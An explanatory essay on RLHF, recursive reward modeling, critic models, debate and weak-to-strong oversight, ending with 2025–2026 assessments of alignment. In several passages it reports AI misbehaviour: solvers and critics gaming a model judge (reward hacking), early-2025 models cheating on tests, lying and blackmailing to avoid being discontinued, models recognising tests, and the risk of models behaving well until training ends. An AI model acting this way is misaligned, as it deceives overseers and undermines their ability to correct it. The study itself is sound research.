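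*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a neater test. Two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so the difference must come from what each model had learned before. The debate is still open. In practice, a higher score on an old test is weak evidence that a reward taught the model anything, unless a random reward fails to produce the same gain.

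### What shares of computing show

Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the version with only supervised training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or about 0.1 percent of the pretraining compute. These figures measure how many calculations a stage needs, not how much it changes the model, though people sometimes cite them to argue that tuning contributes little. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the reward in one run, which used as much compute as a normal run but produced a very different model. The figures also leave out the work of the labellers, who supplied the information about what people wanted.

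According to the SemiAnalysis estimate that Lambert cited in November 2026, post-training and reinforcement learning now use more than half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing, while pretraining's share fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent in late 2026. The amount of computing used for pretraining may still have grown, if the companies' total computing increased more than about tenfold.

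The estimate shows that the leading companies now use reinforcement learning on a scale that Yue and colleagues did not test, so their 2025 finding about small models may not hold for these systems. It does not prove that most of a model's ability now comes from post-training, for the same reason that the 2022 figures did not prove the opposite. Reinforcement learning on long tasks takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate hours of work for each attempt, often with other language models grading it.

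### What made the reward model accurate

Pretraining's least noticed contribution to RLHF is probably that a reward model for text can already process language before it is trained on any comparisons. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiments, enlarging the pretrained network improved the reward model more than adding comparisons did. At the rates measured there, a network ten times as large would add about 6 percentage points of accuracy, while ten times as many comparisons would add less than 4. Some of this advantage may come from size rather than pretraining, since the researchers did not train a large reward model without pretraining.

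A judge that can recognise a good answer may still prefer a worse one. GPT-4o could presumably solve most of the school mathematics problems in the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, but it preferred the model that got 14.7 percent of them right. The researchers had used LIMA's general instructions for comparing two answers, so the judge was probably able to tell which answers were correct but applied the wrong standard. The right standard has to come from human comparisons or a written rubric, and the crowdworkers who rated ChatGPT's imitators so highly would have supplied a poor one.

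## Book summaries, critiques and the attempt to make evaluation recursive

The 2018 proposal suggested that when people are poor judges of a task, agents they have already trained should help with the judging. OpenAI tried this in 2021 on book summaries, which are hard to judge simply because books are long. Contractors took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, so collecting thousands of comparisons between summaries of whole books was infeasible.

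### Summarizing a book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, therefore cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarized these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and kept combining the results until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and needed three rounds of combining. At every step the model also received earlier summaries from the same level as context.

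The training followed OpenAI's 2020 work on Reddit posts, except that contractors also wrote the example summaries. The team began with the opening passages of each book, because the upper levels need sensible summaries to work from. It then added the first combining step, and finally the whole tree. A single task in the tree took a contractor less than a fiftieth of the time needed for a whole book.

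For the final test, the team chose the 40 most popular books published in 2020, according to Goodreads. Two contractors read each book, wrote summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 for about 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for about 15 percent. Human summaries were much better on average, and the model's often read like a list of events.

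Errors accumulated as summaries were combined into higher-level ones, and summaries of whole books got much lower ratings than the output of any single step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand in a dance. The model had not read the rest of the chapter and reported a marriage proposal. A later step that sees only this summary cannot correct the mistake. It also cannot recover a clue that an earlier summary left out as too minor, which is a particular problem with mystery novels.

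Training on the upper levels did not help. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the step that combines them did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. The last large model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues did not find the cause and could not rule out a bug. They noticed that contractors agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so errors at lower levels probably also made the feedback at higher levels worse.

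The project also partly answered whether comparisons are better than imitation, which the Reddit experiments had left open. This time the same contractors supplied both kinds of data. On the opening passages, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 example summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 examples. With half as much data, there was no real difference. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect.

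### Dividing the task or dividing the judgement

The book project divided up the task, whereas the 2018 proposal divides up the evaluation. In the proposal's novel-writing example, the agent writes the whole book and the helpers only report on it, so the agent can work in ways nobody would have suggested. A model that builds its answer from prescribed pieces loses much of that freedom, and some tasks cannot be divided at all.

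Wu and colleagues wrote that their method counts as recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help a person judge the higher ones. But they told contractors to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given. At the upper levels that text consisted of other summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake deserved a good rating.

An appendix describes a version closer to the 2018 idea. The contractor would judge a summary against the corresponding part of the book, using the model's lower-level summaries as an aid and returning to the original text when those seemed confusing. The researchers thought this might have limited the build-up of errors. They did not try it because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and because it would have made the contractors' work harder.

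### Critiques that help people find flaws

OpenAI's next project did divide up the evaluation. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model pointed out that it was set in a video game. The model learned by imitating human-written critiques, without reinforcement learning.

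Contractors then looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50 percent more flaws in roughly the same time, though most of the additional flaws were minor. They found at least one flaw in 78 percent of the summaries written by the model, up from 54 percent without critiques, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6.

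People may accept criticisms that are wrong, so listing more flaws does not prove better judgement. The researchers therefore had contractors write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Other contractors found the hidden flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with critiques to help them. The share of their criticisms that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed (73 percent alone, 71 percent with help). This is good evidence that the critiques improved people's judgement, though the task takes about ten minutes at most and people can already do it reasonably well.

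A critic is less useful if it can detect a bad answer but cannot say what is wrong with it. To measure the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to each question and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The second used its written critiques, with a person judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. On summaries, choosing by the model's estimates gave better answers than choosing by its critiques, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. On addition and reading comprehension, choosing by critiques gave better answers.

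The gap on summaries suggests that models have relevant knowledge they do not put into words. Part of the gap may be harmless, because a model can guess from an answer's style that it probably contains a flaw without knowing of a specific one. More encouragingly, larger models were better at criticizing their own answers, even though their mistakes were harder to criticize.

The project did not get as far as recursion. Saunders and colleagues did not train a summarizer on the assisted judgements or train "critiquers of critiquers", leaving both for later work.

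### Real and invented bugs

Two years later OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that reviews code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one, so they knew what a good critique should mention. They also checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the code to supply the comparisons for RLHF.

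CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

The team also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. A second person who checked the problems the critic reported found a serious fault 24 percent of the time. Without critiques, a second contractor rated such answers as seriously flawed only 6 percent of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged, but they suggest that ordinary human labels miss many faults.

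The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques with more objections caught more real bugs and invented more false ones. To control this balance, the researchers generated 28 critiques per program and kept the one with the highest value of

$$r(c) + \lambda\, n(c)$$

where r(c) is the reward model's score for critique c, n(c) is the number of places in the code it objects to, and λ sets how much thoroughness counts. Suppose one critique makes two objections and scores 1.0, and another makes five and scores 0.4. With λ at 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With λ at 0.3 they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one wins.

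Contractors who started with CriticGPT's comments and edited or deleted them caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They were much more thorough than contractors working without help, but reported more false bugs than those contractors did.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data, because running RLHF separately for each setting was too expensive. They also did not test whether a model trained on assisted judgements writes better code, which is the goal of the method. It might not, because a critic could introduce consistent errors, which a policy can exploit more easily than scattered human mistakes. The code in the tests came from ChatGPT's training pipeline, but the paper reports no use of the critics in training ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as only the first step of recursive reward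 modeling and leave open whether a second step would work.

### One adviser or two

A helper can mislead the person it is supposed to help, though early results were encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant or the people alone. Two later papers show how help can go wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI fact-checker was significantly less accurate than human raters on the cases where it was least confident, which are the cases left for people to judge. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded unsure people of false claims as easily as of true ones. Only people who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead.

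Debate addresses this by giving the judge an opponent's reply. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the models had read but the judges had not. The models could show the judge verified quotations. In the version with a single adviser, the adviser argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

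| What the judge received | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two possible answers | 60% | 48% |
| Arguments from one adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate between two models | 88% | 76% |

As the models became more persuasive, model judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after hearing one adviser.

Much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks with models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. But it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the judge couldn't see the source text, and even then it was no better than showing the judge the text. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judge lacked ability rather than information, debate helped a little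 or not at all. Neither study trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts.

### Training with a weaker judge

If a judge gets no help, a strong model might still learn the right behaviour from its flawed labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by fine-tuning a strong model on the labels of a weaker one. They measured how much of the difference between the two models survived:

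$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a strong model that reaches 70 percent with the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap. On standard language tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that favored GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80 percent of the gap. But in predicting the human comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward model, strong models usually recovered only about 10 percent.

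The same experiments tried a chain in which each model labelled data for a slightly stronger one. This helped with chess puzzles, made little difference on the language tests and brought no gain in reward modeling. The models replaced the judge, whereas in the 2018 proposal they would help one. The chain is still one of the few direct tests of whether small steps work better than a single large one.

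The best recent experiment combines a weak judge with a trained critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticize its own solutions. A smaller Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

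Without the critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 percent and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed 2.1 points, or about 45 percent, of the 4.7-point gap between training without the critic and training on correct answers. This stability matters more than the 2.1-point higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

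The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs its objections grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit fixed this but left less room for careful explanation. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. No person took part in the judging, so the experiment shows that a critic can protect an AI judge from exploitation, but not whether it would protect a human one.

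### Why the recursion stalled

After the book project, none of these experiments used one trained assistant to help people train the next, more capable one. At first, the models were too weak. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled that he had expected debate and decomposition to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. The 2022 results fit this explanation, since the smallest models in that project could not use critiques to improve their own summaries. But by 2024 a critic model was catching more planted bugs than paid reviewers, so weak models cannot explain why the experiments still lacked this step after that.

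Companies also did not need recursion to build assistants that customers wanted, because ordinary RLHF was enough while people could judge answers directly. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 interview by Daniel Filan, Leike said that RLHF "just won't scale" because it assumes that people understand in detail what a system is doing, and he called AI-assisted evaluation its natural continuation. The faults that CriticGPT found in supposedly flawless answers suggest that human labels were already less accurate than they looked, although they were still good enough for training commercial chatbots.

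Automatic checks then became available in mathematics and programming, the fields where critic models had looked most promising. Kenton and colleagues point out that anyone who has correct labels would simply train on them. For tasks without such labels, a model that grades answers by itself is cheaper than one that helps a person grade them.

Changes of staff probably mattered less. Irving and Christiano had both left OpenAI by early 2021, and the work on products moved to a separate team. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new group, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to work out how to align superhuman systems within four years. CriticGPT came from that group, but Leike had left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared. Google DeepMind had more continuity, with several of the same researchers, including Rohin Shah, working on its debate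 papers of 2024 and 2026, yet that work was also limited to a single helper or a short exchange.

Another explanation is that higher levels have mostly had disappointing results when researchers tried them. Training on the upper levels of the book tree did not improve the summaries, the chain of models added nothing in reward modeling, and nested oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. These are only a few experiments, most of them on old models, but they leave a developer in 2026 with little evidence that a second level would be worthwhile. Weak models best explain the delay until about 2023, while cheaper substitutes and this lack of evidence best explain the delay since then.

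### Whether model graders count as recursion

AI models now grade much of the work of other AI models. Whether this counts as recursive reward modeling, the idea proposed in 2018, depends on the definition. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as a series of ever more capable models that learn to predict human preferences and then give feedback to other models. Many of today's graders would qualify under that description, which does not mention a person who judges with the models' help. The original proposal is stricter. It requires that a person still do the judging, that the model helping them be trained through reward modeling, and that the step repeat with a more capable agent.

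The cases are mixed, as two recent graders show. *ToolRM* (2025) trains a grader on labelled pairs of answers and rewards it automatically for picking the preferred one, so the training involves no reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026) comes closer to recursive evaluation. It uses human-written critiques to train a model that judges critiques, and this model then helps train the grader. The 2022 project had suggested such a critic of critics, but the finished grader works without a person.

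| System | A person judges with its help | It learned through reward modeling | The step repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critiques of summaries, 2022 | Yes | No | No |
| CriticGPT, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| *ToolRM* | No | No | No |
| *EnGRICH* | No | Partly | Partly |
| Debate training, 2026 | No | No | Partly, when the solver replies |

Only the book project meets all three conditions, by dividing the task instead of the evaluation. CriticGPT is the clearest example of a single step of the kind proposed in 2018.

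General-purpose assistants used as graders are harder to classify. Many of them probably learned partly from human comparisons, which would satisfy the second condition. If developers use each generation of models to grade the next, which Kenton and colleagues consider natural, the step also repeats. But no person is doing the grading, and the 2018 argument relies on the user's judgement at every step. Without people in the chain, a mistake can pass from each generation to the next with nobody in a position to notice it.

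## Judging the bet by adoption and by progress toward superhuman systems

People who disagree about whether reward modeling succeeded often agree about what happened but judge it by different standards. Judged by adoption, the bet succeeded if developers use the method and it makes models do what users ask. Progress toward superhuman systems is a stricter standard, which the bet meets only if the method still works when people cannot judge the output. Leike and colleagues themselves made this the first requirement of their 2018 proposal, and wrote that a solution that fails to scale along with the agents "can only serve as a stopgap".

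### Success by adoption

Within about five years of the Atari experiments, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all trained assistants on human comparisons. Even people who doubt the method's long-term value accept that it spread. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which is mostly about RLHF's flaws, calls it the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls RLHF "a very successful practical technique" but argues that much alignment work makes a catastrophe more likely.

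Companies adopted RLHF because customers preferred the results and because it cost little compared with pretraining, which is roughly what the 2018 proposal meant by an economical solution.

It is less clear whether RLHF makes models do what users ask. Models trained this way followed instructions better than base models did, but Casper and colleagues listed some that had leaked private information, made up facts and flattered their users. Users could also write prompts that bypassed the models' restrictions (jailbreaking). Human comparisons now play a smaller part in training, so adoption is stronger evidence for the general idea of training on a learned judgement than for the original method.

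### Rivals for the title

Interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, has long had more prestige than RLHF. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, calls it probably the most broadly respected direction in the field but expresses doubt that researchers can reverse-engineer a much larger model in time. The essay describes RLHF and its variants as what all the labs were actually using.

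Some leading interpretability researchers have since lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods it could test on concrete tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), his example of useful work was an Anthropic study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In that study, simple steering, which directly adjusts the network's internal activity, worked better than more complex methods.

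Interpretability is much less widely adopted than RLHF, and it helps researchers inspect models trained by other methods. By the stricter standard of progress toward superhuman systems, it may be more promising than RLHF because it doesn't require anyone to judge the model's output. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, makes this argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). A more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but it's not clear that it gets better at doing so without thinking about the test.

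Adversarial testing means searching for situations in which a model misbehaves. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes an automated version that Anthropic uses. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown or a job as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the target model to behave badly. A separate model then judges the record of the interaction. Leike considers this the best available measure of how aligned a model is, though a very imperfect one. It complements RLHF more than it competes with it, since finding a fault does not fix it, and the 2018 proposal had already recommended searching for loopholes. It also shares RLHF's main weakness, which is that it needs a judge that can recognise bad behaviour.

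The strongest rival to reward modeling may be pretraining on human text, which nobody proposed as an alignment method. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, prominent researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn to understand human values. Pretraining then gave models much of that understanding before anyone compared their answers. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, told the publication that models now understand human values "fairly innately". The 2018 proposal was right that a model can learn fuzzy intentions from data, but most of the data turned out to be ordinary writing. RLHF got models to act on what they had learned.

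### Would developers have found it anyway?

In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that RLHF was definitely going to happen sooner or later, and that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization. To be convinced, Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team at another company with no ties to Christiano's team. He did not count Anthropic, because much of its staff had come from OpenAI.

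DeepMind is not a clean example either. It had trained Sparrow on human preferences before ChatGPT came out, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI. Google's LaMDA is a cleaner example. It learned from human ratings without reinforcement learning, which fits Christiano's guess that companies without RLHF would have used cruder methods that worked about as well.

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the safety researchers who developed RLHF either achieved nothing, because developers would have found it anyway, or did harm by advancing AI. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", since the main effect of most research is to make something happen sooner. He also rejected the second conclusion, because any harm from advancing AI has to be weighed against the benefits of the work.

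This reply is sound, but the value of the bet then depends on what researchers did with the extra time. Christiano conceded that this was the most compelling argument against his impact. Most of the methods meant to follow RLHF worked poorly on models the size of GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas that suited smaller models. The objection is about how much credit the early researchers deserve, not whether the method works.

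### Whether the research did harm

Habryka mainly argued that RLHF sped up a dangerous technology by removing an obstacle to selling language models. He estimated that ChatGPT had increased AI investment by $10 billion, which Christiano at first found unreasonable. But Habryka was defining AI investment broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent on that total.

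They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These estimates rest on little more than intuition, as both men more or less admitted. Habryka worried at least as much about the number of competitors. He thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AI labs, and that their race would make regulation harder.

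Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He expected most useful safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so he preferred a world where training such a system costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements in the tax system in the hope that more painful taxes would turn people against new ones.

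Critics also argue that RLHF hides problems, because it removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a deliberately weak judge and check the results with a stronger one. The later experiments on misleading answers and weak judges took much the same approach.

Nielsen's objection would hold even if RLHF worked perfectly. He calls alignment research "market-supplied safety", which companies pay for because it makes their products acceptable to customers and governments. In his view, the main danger is the destructive power that very capable AI gives to whoever controls it. Techniques that make a chatbot polite also attract money to the field, and armies or criminals can adapt them for other ends. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps up to a point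 but is not the same as swimming fast. His argument is about priorities and applies to any commercially useful alignment method. It is weaker against RLHF in particular, because he does not show that companies would have built less powerful systems without it.

Both sides tend to overlook that the more RLHF contributed to ChatGPT, the better the bet looks by adoption and the more responsible it is for the resulting race. If imitation works nearly as well, as Christiano argues in defence of the work, RLHF deserves less blame for the race but also less credit for the adoption, by about the same amount.

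### The argument that RLHF does not lead further

The case against RLHF on the stricter measure, progress toward superhuman systems, has three premises. First, training requires a judgement of what the model did. Second, on hard enough tasks, people's judgements are wrong in ways that care and money cannot fix. Third, a policy trained on such judgements may learn to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task.

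Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, such as careless raters, and fundamental ones, which nobody could fully solve without replacing RLHF with another method. The fundamental problems include people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks and models' ability to mislead people. David Krueger, one of the survey's 32 authors, also co-wrote the 2018 proposal.

In one of their examples, judges have a blind spot that no amount of data corrects. They always rate action A as worth 1. They recognise action B as worth 10 in 40 percent of cases, but overlook its merits in the rest and rate it 0, so their average rating for B is 4. Yet in a direct comparison they pick A 60 percent of the time, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A about 0.4 higher and training steers the policy towards A. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

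Developers may miss such an error if they test the policy by asking people whether they like it, as happened with the GPT-4o update. Casper and colleagues also list inner alignment as a fundamental problem, because even perfect judges could not guarantee that a policy learns the right goal.

They conclude that developers should treat RLHF as one of several layers of protection, chosen to fail in different ways. They admit that such layers may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems are common across machine learning.

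### How well the premises hold

Even if training needs a judgement, a person does not necessarily have to make it. Perhaps only a handful of specialists could assess a long mathematical proof by reading it, but if the proof also comes in a formal version, a program can check each logical step. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. This does not help with judging advice or research plans, which have no formal statement to check.

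For tasks without a checker, defenders of RLHF rely on the same assumption that evaluation is easier than production. But a task can be easier to judge than to do and still be too hard for any person to judge. As models improve and people do not, more tasks will fall into that group. The assumption therefore supports superhuman performance only up to some limit, beyond which people need help judging. Critic models have provided some help, but nobody has made the process recursive.

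Christiano thought the pessimists were overconfident in the premise about satisfying the judge. He called it a completely open empirical question whether models would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures. He wrote that the existing arguments made such deception plausible but could not justify a probability of 90 percent rather than 50. Most of those arguments also apply only to systems above human level, and nobody knows how far above.

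### Why a limited method might still be worth having

Christiano built the simple version of RLHF to get people working on its deeper problems, so his main defence of the work never required RLHF to be sufficient. Few researchers will work on a speculative failure of a method that nobody has built, especially while ordinary models misbehave in more mundane ways. Debate and recursive reward modeling, which he thought were plausible ways to align mildly superhuman systems, also need the same techniques, because both learn a reward from an expensive judge.

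This defence has held up fairly well. Researchers could measure overoptimization, sycophancy and misleading answers only after someone had trained models on human approval, and OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT. But the argument only makes RLHF a prerequisite for further progress, so labs could use RLHF for years without making that progress.

Christiano drew that distinction himself in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he asked readers to reject any vague association between "RLHF progress" and "alignment progress". He argued that work on RLHF should have to show that it addresses an important failure. His examples included training models to answer more correctly in fields where people can't easily judge the answers and no other feedback is available, and making models reliable where failures are too rare or too damaging to learn from. A method that only halved the number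 of comparisons needed to train the same chatbot would not obviously meet that standard.

### Assessments from late 2025 and 2026

Present models behave better than many researchers had feared. Leike recalls that in early 2025 he was worried by the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would readily blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. He wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about these worries, which he says did not age well. In automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models from May, and Opus 4.5 was better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5.

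These are a developer's measurements of its own models, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Leike thinks this effect was small for Anthropic's models. When the company removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, the model became less aware of tests and also less misaligned.

Leike mentions fixing the blackmail with some supervised training data, some prompts for reinforcement learning and some synthetic data for reward modeling. Reward modeling, which the 2018 proposal bet on, was therefore still part of the fix, but only one part, and it may not have involved people comparing answers.

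Leike nevertheless describes all this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Anthropic spent much of 2025 applying assisted evaluation to hard tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress. His optimism rests on a more modest goal, a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that people can trust to do it. Experts could still check its work. A reader of his post objected that science corrects itself because researchers make different mistakes, while copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

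Hubinger also considers most current models fairly well aligned but expects the hard part to come later. When a person can check what a model did, developers have a ground truth to work from, and he thinks they can handle such problems. They would not have that ground truth for a system smarter than its overseers. He separately estimated the chance of catastrophe from three ways a model might acquire bad goals.

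| Source of the bad goals | Estimate in early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but so far in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet |

The last of these worries him most. Training a model to run a business over a long period rewards it for acquiring money and influence. If the model develops goals of its own, it has a reason to behave well until training ends, after which rewards no longer change those goals. A more accurate reward model would not help, since the behaviour it scores is already good. Developers have moved to longer tasks since he wrote, but 93 minutes of software engineering is still far from running a company.

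Others have become even more optimistic. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso left his job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Stuart Russell believes safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer.

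In March 2026, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026) that alignment was improving as models became more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes. He listed dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to deliberate attacks as unsolved problems. He also rejected the idea that current alignment is good enough for AI systems to take over the research.

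Barak and Hubinger disagree about whether models have already outgrown human supervision. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that people could still understand what models do by reading the records, and needed a model's help only because the records were long. A few months later, Barak wrote that AI had arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision could keep it safe, but that alignment had kept improving when it could have levelled off instead "as RLHF runs out of steam".

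If Barak is right, this is some of the first real evidence on the stricter standard. But the improvement he describes depends on models monitoring other models, which works only as long as the monitors do not scheme or collude. He has seen little sign of either so far. He warned that if that changed, it would be hard even to measure how aligned the models are.
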